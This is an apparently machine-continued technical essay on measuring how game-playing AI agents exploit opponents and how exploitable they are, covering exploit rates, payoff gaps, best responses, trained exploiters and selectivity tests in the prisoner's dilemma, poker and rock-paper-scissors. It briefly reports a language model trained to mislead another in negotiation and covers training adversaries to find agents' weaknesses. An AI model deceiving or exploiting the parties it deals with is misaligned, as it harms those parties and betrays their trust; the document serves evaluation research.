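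A test of a trained agent should use new opponent strategies as well as new stories around the game. Hsing and colleagues trained their model on the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma in which two teams of five discuss each round and then vote. They wrote eight versions of the game, used five (on climate policy and vaccine sharing, among others) to produce training data, and kept three for testing. In the test versions, adding one fine-tuned agent to a team of unmodified ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. But the main experiments used an opponent that always defects, which was one of the nine scripted opponents used to produce the training data, so only the stories were new to the model.

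The opponent always defects, so the team never has an opportunity to exploit it. The 62.2% therefore measures the team's willingness to cooperate with a defector, which is what the researchers set out to spread. It does not show how the team would treat a trusting opponent.

A held-out opponent must also behave differently from the training opponents in a way that the agent can notice. If the agent trained against tit-for-tat and the test uses grim trigger, the two opponents behave identically until the agent defects. A player that cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does would be a better addition, as would a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) includes a forgiving version in its tournaments that ignores one defection in ten.

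Language models pose an extra difficulty because they have probably read about the classic strategies. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) makes these strategies even easier to recognise by naming the game as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, giving the number of rounds left, and suggesting that the model look for "strategies like Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect". A model that defects after such a hint may be applying textbook advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros made memorised advice less useful by ending matches at random, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of stopping after each round, depending on the tournament.

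### Exploit rates

In the prisoner's dilemma, let *T* be the number of rounds. Let *O* be the number of opportunities, meaning rounds in which the other player cooperates, and let *E* be the number of those in which the agent defects. Three exploit rates follow:

$$\text{per round} = \frac{E}{T} \qquad \text{per opportunity} = \frac{E}{O} \qquad \text{per episode} = \frac{\text{episodes with } E \geq k}{\text{all episodes}}$$

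The rate per round shows how often the agent exploited this opponent, while the rate per opportunity shows how often it did so when it had the chance. If the opponent never cooperates, *O* is zero and the rate per opportunity is undefined. The evaluator should leave it blank, because entering 0% would make the agent look restrained when it never had a chance to exploit. Over many episodes with the same opponent, it is best to add up all the *E*s and all the *O*s before dividing, so that an episode with one opportunity doesn't count as much as an episode with ten.

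The rate per episode counts an episode as exploitative if the agent defects at least *k* times. With *k* = 1, the rate depends heavily on the length of the game. An agent that defects by accident in 5% of rounds against AllC exploits it at least once in 40% of ten-round episodes and in 92% of 50-round episodes. This measure suits games in which one act decides the outcome, such as a false statement in a negotiation. The denominator should then include only episodes in which the statement could have benefited the agent. For the claim that scissors beat rock, the agent must have held scissors against rock.

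These formulas count every defection against a cooperating player, including retaliation. When tit-for-tat retaliates against a player who defects only in round three, its exploit rate is one in nine opportunities, or 11%, although it broke no norm. If the evaluator has chosen the norm against defecting after the other player has cooperated, *O* should count only the rounds that follow a cooperation by the other player. *E* should count the agent's defections in those rounds, which makes tit-for-tat's rate zero.

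Hsing and colleagues use a similar fraction for the opposite behaviour when they select training examples. They divide the number of times a team cooperated right after the other team defected by the number of rounds that followed such a defection. This measure is undefined against AllC, just as the exploit rate per opportunity is undefined against AllD.

### Measures based on payoffs

Exploit rates ignore how much each player gained or lost. Three other measures use the final scores:

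$$\text{payoff gap} = \text{own} - \text{other}$$

$$\text{other player's loss} = \text{fair baseline} - \text{other}$$

$$\text{relative advantage} = \frac{\text{own} - \text{other}}{\text{own} + \text{other}}$$

With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a round in which only the agent defects adds 5 to the payoff gap, a round in which only the other player defects subtracts 5, and the remaining rounds add nothing. The gap is therefore 5 times the difference between the agent's number of defections and the other player's.

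The gap also tends to grow with the length of the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports score differences from a tournament between language models and classic strategies, with matches of either 50 rounds or a random length that averages 20. Comparing these matches requires dividing the gap by the number of rounds, but the average can hide whether an agent gained repeatedly or only once. A constant defector outscores AllC by 5 points in every round, but it outscores tit-for-tat by 5 points only in the first, which averages 0.5 a round over ten rounds and 0.1 over 50.

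The other player's loss over ten rounds is the 30 points it would earn from mutual cooperation minus its actual score. Each round in which the agent exploits the other player adds 3 to the loss, each round of mutual defection adds 2, and each round in which only the other player defects subtracts 2.

Relative advantage comes from GTBench, where Duan and colleagues call it normalized relative advantage. They add up each player's scores over all matches before applying the formula. In zero-sum games, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model with 30 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses has 35 points to its opponent's 15, so its relative advantage is 20/50, or 0.4. In these games, relative advantage measures playing strength. In general-sum games, the formula uses the players' payoffs, and a positive value means only that the agent received more than the other player.

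GTBench describes the measure as running from −1 to 1, but this holds only if neither total is negative. In the Red-Black Game, each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gets 6 and the other loses 6. After a single round of that kind, the payoffs add up to zero and the formula is undefined. Over ten rounds, ignoring the game's bonus rounds, a team that always defects against tit-for-tat ends with −21 points to the other's −33. Its relative advantage is 12/−54, or −0.22, even though it finished 12 points ahead. Evaluators should therefore check that all payoffs are zero or more before using relative advantage.

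### Ten rounds worked out

The table shows these measures for ten-round games, with mutual cooperation as the fair baseline. The coin-flipper defects with probability one half each round. The extortioner uses Press and Dyson's χ = 3 strategy and cooperates in the first round. The results for both are expected values.

| Agent and other player | Points | Exploit rate per round | Exploit rate per opportunity | Payoff gap | Other's loss | Relative advantage |
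|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD against AllC | 50, 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
| AllD against tit-for-tat | 14, 9 | 10% | 100% | 5 | 21 | 0.22 |
| AllD against AllD | 10, 10 | 0% | No opportunities | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Defects only in round ten, against tit-for-tat | 32, 27 | 10% | 10% | 5 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Coin-flipper against AllC | 40, 15 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Coin-flipper against tit-for-tat | 24.25, 21.75 | 27.5% | 50% | 2.5 | 8.25 | 0.05 |
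| Extortioner against AllC | 35.6, 21.7 | 28% | 28% | 13.9 | 8.3 | 0.24 |

The first three rows show the same agent against different opponents. Its exploit rate per round falls from 100% to 10% to zero. Its rate per opportunity is 100% whenever it is defined, but against tit-for-tat it is based on only one opportunity per game.

Against tit-for-tat, AllD and the late defector have the same exploit rate per round, 10%, and the same payoff gap. Their rates per opportunity differ because AllD took its only opportunity, while the late defector passed up nine out of ten. The other player's loss also differs, at 21 points against AllD and 3 against the late defector. Only 3 of those 21 points come from the round in which AllD exploited tit-for-tat, and the other 18 come from nine rounds of mutual defection. When AllD plays AllD, the loss is 20 points even though neither player exploits the other.

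The payoff gap against tit-for-tat is 5 if the agent defects in round ten and zero if it doesn't, whatever happened before. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, so it defects exactly as often as the agent did in the first nine rounds. The relative advantage can't exceed 0.22 for the same reason. GTBench uses tit-for-tat as its main scripted opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. Its results can show whether a model matches its opponent's score, but a low relative advantage against tit-for-tat is no evidence that the model plays fairly.

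The coin-flipper has no aim, yet it scores higher than the extortioner on every measure against AllC. Against tit-for-tat, its exploit rate per round is 27.5%, compared with 10% for AllD, because its accidental cooperation leads tit-for-tat to cooperate again, and it then defects in half of the rounds when tit-for-tat cooperates. A model that was damaged by training or misread the rules could produce similar numbers. It is therefore worth including a coin-flipper row in any table of results, since a rate near the coin-flipper's may be noise.

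An exploit rate is a property of a pair of players, and with language models it also depends on the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instruction, to be strategic and maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In ten-round games with the payoffs used here, changing only the format shifted its cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. An evaluator should use the same prompt for all the agents being compared, and repeat at least part of the test with a reworded prompt.

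### How the mix of opponents sets the average

Evaluators often average an agent's exploit rate over a pool of opponents, so the result depends on the mix of opponents as well as on the agent. AllD's exploit rate per round is 37% if AllC, tit-for-tat and AllD each make up a third of the pool. It is 81% if the pool is 80% AllC and 10% each of the others, and 11% if it is 80% AllD and 10% each of the others.

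The mix of opponents can change which of two agents appears more exploitative. Suppose a pool contains only AllC and tit-for-tat, and let *w* be the share of AllC. The constant defector's rate per round is then 10% + 90% × *w*, and the coin-flipper's is 27.5% + 22.5% × *w*. If AllC makes up less than about 26% of the pool, the coin-flipper has the higher rate, even though the constant defector never cooperates.

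Rates per opportunity can be combined across opponents by pooling the opportunities or by averaging the opponents' rates. Suppose an agent similar to Llama3 in the study by Fontana and colleagues always cooperates with AllC and always defects against tit-for-tat. In one game against each, it takes none of its ten opportunities to exploit AllC and the only one it has against tit-for-tat. Pooling gives an exploit rate of 1/11, or 9%, and averaging gives 50%. Pooling gives the most weight to the opponents that cooperate most, while averaging gives every opponent equal weight, even one that offered a single opportunity. It is safest to report the rate for each opponent and state the weights used in any average.

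*You Only Align Once* shows the effect of the population mix in real data. When trained Altruists made up 20% of the population, 83% of encounters between an Altruist and a Normie led to a trade, against 34.5% of those between two Normies. When Altruists made up half the population, the figures were 76% and 38%. If Normies met others in proportion to their numbers, their overall success rate would have been about 44% in the first population and 57% in the second. Most of that rise comes from meeting more Altruists, because Normies treated one another only slightly better. Hsing and colleagues report encounters between Normies separately, which keeps the effect of the mix from being mistaken for a change in how Normies treat one another.

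Varied populations are useful because nobody can anticipate every kind of partner an agent will meet. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, had the strategies converted into computer programs, and played every program against every other for 1,000 rounds. Such programs are more varied than the classic strategies and, unlike a live language model, follow the same rules each time.

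Exploitation is harder to measure in an evolving population. Payne and Alloui-Cros began each main tournament with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy with two copies that scored 25% above average had about three in the next phase (2 × 1.25² = 3.1). They report that Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even where this greatly lowered their scores. But the mix of opponents changed between phases, so a change in a model's average score may come from the population rather than the model. The ten classic strategies also include neither AllC nor AllD. To compare agents on exploitation, an evaluator should keep the population fixed and add those two.

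### Moves that the agent did not choose

A language model sometimes replies with an explanation and no move, or names both moves, but the program that runs the game still has to enter one. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, the program asked once more and entered a defection if it still couldn't read the answer. This rule can overstate exploitation, although they describe it as a conservative choice that avoids dropping failed episodes. Every defection entered this way against a cooperating opponent counts against the agent, even if the agent didn't choose to defect.

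Suppose a model always chooses to cooperate, but 5% of its answers are still unreadable after the second try and are recorded as defections. Against AllC, its recorded exploit rate is 5%. Grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the model's first nine answers is recorded as a defection. If that happens, the model appears in the log to have provoked its opponent and ended the cooperation.

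The problem is worse when training changes how well a model follows the format. If 8% of the base model's answers are unreadable and only 1% of the trained model's are, the exploit rate against AllC appears to fall by 7 percentage points even if both models always chose to cooperate. Training often reduces unreadable answers, sometimes by design, as with Tennant and colleagues' penalty for invalid answers. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by Ye and colleagues, holds the settings for reading answers fixed within each comparison. This is necessary but doesn't remove the bias, because a fixed rule still affects two models differently if one of them breaks the format more often.

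Recording a failed move as cooperation instead only reverses the error. Leaving out failed games makes the remaining games an unfair sample of a model's play if the model fails more often in some situations than in others, such as after its opponent has defected. Duan and colleagues, for example, report results over 50 "valid matches" for each pairing, with completion rates of at least 90%.

Arumugam and colleagues found unreadable answers in 3–9% of rounds, depending on the game and model. In those rounds, their program keeps the model's reasoning, adds a short request for the final action, and takes the permitted action to which the model assigns the highest probability. This comes closer to the model's own choice than a fixed default. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and it always picks the most likely action, while normal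 sampling would sometimes pick another.

Some tournaments also change moves on purpose. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* gave each player's move a 10% chance of being switched in some matches, to see which strategies could cope with mistakes. An agent that chose to cooperate in every round would show an exploit rate of about 10% there if the evaluator counted the moves as played. The log should therefore contain both the chosen and the played moves, so that the evaluator can calculate the exploit rate from the chosen moves and use the played ones to explain the payoffs.

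The log should record unreadable answers as a separate category, whatever move the program enters for them, so that the evaluator can calculate the exploit rate with them counted as cooperation and again as defection. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities against AllC and cooperates 80 times, defects 12 times and gives 8 unreadable answers. Its exploit rate is 12% if all eight count as cooperation and 20% if they all count as defection, so it can't be ranked above or below a second agent with a rate of 17% and no unreadable answers. These limits are exact against AllC, because AllC plays the same whatever the program enters. They are only approximate against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the opponent has already reacted to the move the program entered, and the evaluator would have to replay the game from that round to see how the other move would have changed it.

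## Measuring how far the agent itself can be exploited

Exploit rates measure how much an agent takes from others, but not how much it could lose to them. Training that raises an agent's exploit rate can also make the agent easier to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper profits from the player who plays rock half the time, but it would lose a point every round to anyone who always plays scissors. Playing each move a third of the time avoids that risk but earns nothing from the rock player.

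A trained agent therefore needs an exploitability score as well as an exploit rate. The two measures differ in which player the evaluator holds fixed. An exploit rate records what the agent does to fixed opponents, while exploitability is measured by fixing the agent and looking for the opponent that does best against it. Papers use similar words for both. For example, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) write in *Approximate Exploitability* that one card-playing program "exploits" another by 0.72 points a game. That number is the winner's margin in ordinary matches, and the loser's exploitability was more than three times as large.

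### Exact best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, finding the best opponent takes three short calculations. Suppose the agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent | Wins | Loses | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

An opponent that mixes moves gets an average of these three results, so no mix can score more than always playing paper. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.25 points a round.

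Suppose the evaluator's pool of opponents contains only "always scissors". This opponent loses 0.25 a round to the agent, so the test shows no weakness, and adding "always rock" to the pool would not change that. The best opponent in a pool can never do better than the best opponent of all, so a pool gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the agent loses to an opponent in the pool, it is exploitable, but an agent that beats the whole pool may still lose to an opponent outside it.

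Researchers often add up the possible gains over all players, a measure called NashConv. Let π be the players' strategies and *u*ᵢ the expected payoff of player *i*:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big] \qquad \text{exploitability} = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}$$

Each bracketed term is the amount player *i* would gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. NashConv is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both players use the 50-25-25 policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25.

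In a game with hidden information, the best response has to work with what the opponent can see. Kuhn poker is a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Either player may then bet one more chip, which the other must match or fold. Suppose the agent bets or calls whenever it can. The best reply depends on the opponent's card:

- With the king, calling wins 2 chips.
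- With the queen, calling wins 2 chips or loses 2 with equal chance, because the agent holds the jack or the king. The average of 0 is better than losing 1 chip by folding.
- With the jack, calling loses 2 chips and folding loses 1, so the opponent folds.

The opponent averages (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or a third of a chip per hand. The result is the same whichever player acts first, so NashConv is 2/3 and exploitability is 1/3. An opponent that could see the agent's card would call with the queen against the jack and fold it against the king, which would raise its average to half a chip. Software that computes the best response using the agent's hidden card therefore overstates exploitability.

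In longer games, the evaluator finds the best response by starting from the last decisions and working backwards. At each decision, the evaluator weights the possible hidden cards by how likely the deal and the agent's policy make them, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This requires knowing the agent's action probabilities everywhere in the game, which is sometimes practical with a language model. If the prompt shows only the previous round of the prisoner's dilemma, as in the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, the model faces four situations plus the opening move. The evaluator can sample the model many times in each of these five cases and work out the best response to the resulting probabilities.

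*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact method to programs that choose moves by simulating possible continuations. A language model had rewritten the programs over many generations. These programs don't store a table of move probabilities, so the researchers built one for each program by running its search 20 times in every situation a player could face and averaging the results. This is feasible only in small games. Kuhn poker has 12 such situations, Leduc poker (a card game with two betting rounds) has 936, and two-player liar's dice has 24,576.

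| Exploitability (lower is better) | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| Evolved search and evaluation | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with evolved guesses about hidden cards or dice | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

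The evolved search outperformed 15 established methods in tournaments across more than 400 games, yet its exploitability in Leduc poker is about ten times that of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for approaching an equilibrium in poker. Including random play and CFR in a table of exploitability scores helps readers, who can't interpret a figure like 0.9 without knowing what a poor player and a nearly unbeatable one would score.

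The programs in the fifth row also infer the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its actions. At this search budget, this made them more exploitable in Leduc poker and liar's dice, although results varied a lot between runs. Averaged over all conditions and budgets, the increase in exploitability was small but clearer: 0.059 (standard error 0.018) in Leduc poker and 0.021 (0.006) in liar's dice. Li and colleagues explain that an adversary can choose actions that make these inferences wrong.

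Different papers may report results on different scales. Timbers and colleagues give 4.74 for random play in Leduc poker, twice the figure in the table, because they report NashConv instead of exploitability. Papers may also report results per round or per match. The 50-25-25 player's exploitability of 0.25 per round becomes 250 in a match of 1,000 rounds.

### Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma

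In a general-sum game, what an opponent gains by playing the best response can differ from what the agent loses. The table applies the same definitions to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with exploitability calculated for two copies of each agent.

| Agent | Most that an opponent can score | Agent's score against that opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| AllD | 10 | 10 | 0 |
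| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 27 | 2 |
| Always cooperates for nine rounds, then defects | 46 | 1 | 18 |

Low exploitability is not evidence of fair play, because AllD, which always defects, gets a perfect score. AllD can also exploit AllC, which always cooperates, without becoming exploitable itself, unlike an agent that exploits an opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

The last row shows that training against too few opponents can leave an agent exploitable. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so an agent trained only against it has no reason to learn how to respond to a defector. The agent can earn the maximum of 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds whatever happens and defecting in the tenth, but the same strategy would score only 1 point against AllD.

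An opponent that tries to minimize the agent's score may also do more damage than one that tries to maximize its own. Tit-for-tat scores 27 points against its best response but only 9 against AllD. In general-sum games, an evaluator should report both the most an opponent can gain and the lowest score the agent can end up with.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Exact calculation is impossible in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues proposed training an opponent to exploit the agent. Once the agent is frozen, it becomes part of the environment, and finding the best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one learner. Their method combines a neural network with search. The opponent has access to the agent's policy and uses it to estimate which hidden cards the agent is likely to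 hold.

The neural exploiter was first tested in games where the exact NashConv is known. In Leduc poker, it found 86% of the exact NashConv against an agent that plays randomly and 93% against an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agent illustrates why match results are not enough. It lost to a near-equilibrium program by 0.72 a game, but a best response would have beaten it by about 2.39, slightly more than a best response would win against random play. The near-equilibrium program found only 30% of the available gain because it plays safely and does not try to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

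Learned exploiters are much slower than exact calculation in small games. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Learned exploiters are worth using only where the exact method fails.

A learned exploiter also gives a lower bound on how far the agent can be exploited, because a better exploiter might win more. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned exploiter with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and uses a rule of thumb designed for poker. Both played against simple strategies in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em.

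| Frozen strategy | Exact NashConv | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the weakness that the other found almost completely, so an evaluator should try several kinds of exploiter and report the largest gain.

The bound can be far too low if the exploiter never wins during training. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a copy of an AlphaZero-style agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect the exploiter lost every game against these later copies and so received no signal to learn from. The later copies may have had weaknesses that an exploiter with a better starting point would have found.

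In Go, the exploiter beat a strong agent by steering games towards final positions that the agent misjudged under the software's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded those games to the agent. Reading some of the exploiter's games before reporting its score is worthwhile, because the weakness may lie partly in the scoring software.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used this method in liar's poker, where players hold private digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. They trained an agent called Solly by self-play, froze copies from different stages of its training, and trained new exploiters against each. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly. It averaged about 1.0 units a round against copies from an early stage and about 0.25 against copies from later stages. A player who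 won every round with a successful bid would average 2.

The fall suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, but it could also mean that the same amount of exploiter training was no longer enough. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, and it scored no higher, so a shortage of network capacity is unlikely. Another learning algorithm, or an exploiter that used the search method of Timbers and colleagues, might still have found more, and Dewey and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

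In two-player games, Solly won an average of $19 per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and $9 from OpenAI's o3, but lost $12 to an opponent trained to exploit it. Tests against only the two language models would not have revealed this weakness.

For a language model that negotiates, the exploiter could be a second model trained against the frozen agent. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, Qwen learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B in this way, so the training run also tested how exploitable GPT-OSS-120B was. It revealed a serious weakness but could not show how many others there were.

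### How much a pool of opponents misses

Training an exploiter for every agent takes time, so evaluators often rely on a fixed pool of opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures how much exploitability this misses. Its pool contains 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock, and others try to predict the opponent's next move. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds.

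For every program, they recorded the highest score that any member of the pool achieved against it. They then trained eight exploiters against the same program, using two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each, and took the highest score. The pool's best score averaged 316.1 points, which is 75.2% of the trained exploiters' average of 420.3. For most programs, the percentage was between 50% and 100%. The true shortfall may be larger, because the trained exploiters' scores are also only a lower bound on how far each program can be exploited.

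This pool is unusually varied, and many of its members were written to find patterns in an opponent's play. A pool of four fixed strategies should not be expected to do as well.

The results also show that skill at exploiting others does not always come at the price of safety.

| Player | Average score against the pool | Highest score by a pool member against it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288 | 4 |
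| Iocainebot (winner of the first) | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg earns the most from weak players and loses almost nothing to the rest of the pool. Phasenbott earns nearly as much as Iocainebot, but another program can exploit it. Lanctot and colleagues rank players by subtracting how much each can be exploited from how much it earns. A single score is convenient, but it can give the same rank to an agent that earns little and is safe as to one that earns more and is vulnerable, so the results should include both numbers.

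The figure of 9 for random play is a measurement error, since no opponent can expect to win anything from a player that chooses each move a third of the time. With 43 opponents and a limited number of matches, some opponent will score well by luck, and taking the maximum selects that score. Lanctot and colleagues also suggest the program's deterministic random number generator as a possible cause. For the pool's own random player, they averaged 1,000 matches against each opponent and measured an exploitability of only 1.2. To remove the bias from taking the maximum, an evaluator can choose the strongest exploiter using one set of matches and measure its score on a fresh set.

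### When an agent is hard to exploit but plays badly

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, without exchanging messages. To measure an agent's exploitability, the researchers put one exploiter in a game with six copies of the agent. If all seven played equally well, each would win a seventh of the games, or about 14%. The strongest exploiters won 48%.

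They also used a weaker "few-shot" exploiter, which used only a few samples of the moves the agents might make and no guidance from the agents' own networks. Against one of their trained agents, this exploiter's measured advantage was 0.008 with one sample, which is within the margin of error of zero, and 0.129 with four. The strongest exploiter reached 0.341 against the same agent. Reporting only the one-sample result would have made the agent look almost unexploitable.

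Anthony and colleagues warn that low exploitability, even when measured correctly, does not guarantee strong play. Suppose all the agents follow a fixed script and unite against any player who departs from it. An exploiter gains nothing by departing, so measured exploitability is low, but the script may still be a poor way to play Diplomacy. Testing the agents against independently trained players would reveal this weakness.

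In chess, an excellent player that loses to one obscure sequence of moves has the same exploitability as a player that always resigns, because the best response wins every game against both. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training the exploiter needed, which would distinguish the two players.

### Exploiting an opponent without taking too much risk

Some designers claim that their agents exploit weak opponents safely. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes the dilemma they face in zero-sum games. Equilibrium play is too cautious against weak opponents because it ignores their mistakes, but a best response to an estimate of the opponent's strategy leaves the agent unprotected if the estimate is wrong.

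*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the suspected strategy with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything. The solution is an equilibrium strategy at *p* = 0 and a best response to the suspected strategy at *p* = 1. In two-player Texas hold'em, the strategies in between were much harder to exploit than best responses and still profited against the suspected strategy.

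If the agent suspects that it is facing the rock player, for example, the solution changes at two values of *p*.

| *p* | Agent's strategy | Gain per round if the suspicion is right | Largest possible loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain with only a third of the risk, because an opponent that switches to scissors loses to the agent's rock a third of the time. A table like this can include any agent said to balance the two goals, with its gain against weak opponents in one column and its exploitability in the next.

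A stricter standard allows no expected loss. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) studies agents that try to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing themselves at least the value of the game in expectation. In rock-paper-scissors, this standard rules out exploitation. As long as the agent plays each move a third of the time, every opponent breaks even on average, so the agent builds up no expected surplus to risk. If it ever departs from equal play, even after a run of lucky wins, an opponent could play the best counter at that moment and push the agent's expected total below zero.

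Poker gives an agent more room to exploit opponents safely, because some mistakes lose a player chips even against an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, a player who folds the king gives up a certain win. An agent that has gained half a chip in expectation from such mistakes can risk up to half a chip on a more aggressive strategy and still do no worse overall than the value of the game.

These guarantees depend on knowing the equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance. Successful agents for no-limit Texas hold'em instead approximate an equilibrium using simplified versions of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) adds that some methods designed to balance safety and exploitation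 may fail to guarantee safety or to increase profits. An evaluator should therefore measure a "safe" agent's exploitability with the methods above instead of accepting the guarantee.

The word "safe" here refers only to the agent's own payoff. By that standard, even AllD is safe in the prisoner's dilemma.

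## Testing whether the agent responds to the opponent's weakness

An agent that exploits strategically defects more against opponents that are less likely to punish it. Agents that move at random or always defect can also have high exploit rates, but they play the same way against every opponent. To distinguish strategic exploitation from these behaviors, an evaluator has to compare the agent's play against opponents that react differently to defection.

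### Selectivity

The simplest comparison uses one opponent that never retaliates and one that does:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{defection rate against AllC} - \text{defection rate against tit-for-tat}$$

"Selectivity" is a working label for this subtraction, not a standard metric, so anyone who reports it should also give the formula and both rates. The table shows four policies over ten rounds with the usual payoffs.

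| Policy | Defects against AllC | Defects against tit-for-tat | Selectivity | Points against AllC | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40 | 24.25 |
| AllD | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Defects until first punished, then cooperates | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 50 | 27 |

AllC never defects, so the last policy defects against it in all ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the agent defects in round one and gets 5 points. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round two, but the players move at the same time, so the agent defects again and each gets 1 point. In round three the agent cooperates while tit-for-tat copies the agent's defection from round two, so the agent gets 0. Both cooperate in the other seven rounds, which brings the agent's total to 5 + 1 + 0 + 21 = 27.

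This policy scores 20 points more against AllC than cooperating throughout would, and 3 points less against tit-for-tat. It therefore scores higher on average when AllC makes up more than 3/23 of the opponents, or about 13%. Training can reward this kind of probing even when most opponents retaliate.

The formula uses defection rates instead of exploit rates per round because AllD's exploit rate is 90 points lower against tit-for-tat than against AllC, even though AllD defects every round in both games.

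An agent with zero selectivity can still harm its opponent or exploit it strategically. AllD, for example, leaves AllC with nothing. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has a defection rate of 10% against both AllC and tit-for-tat, although it defects in the one round where its opponent can't punish it. Selectivity can even be negative for the χ = 3 extortioner, which keeps three times as much of the gains from cooperation as its partner. Over ten rounds it defects 27.8% of the time against AllC and 41.4% against tit-for-tat, a selectivity of −13.6 points. It defects more against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat answers its defections, and once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again.

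Chance also affects selectivity, which is the difference between two noisy rates. If the coin-flipper plays only one ten-round game against each opponent, its selectivity has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A model may also have been selective before the training under study, so measuring the effect of that training requires subtracting the base model's selectivity from the trained model's.

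### Related measures

The closest published measure is how a model reacts to its opponent's last move. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. For each model, he calculated how often it cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after it defected, pooling all opponents and several cooperation games.

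| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

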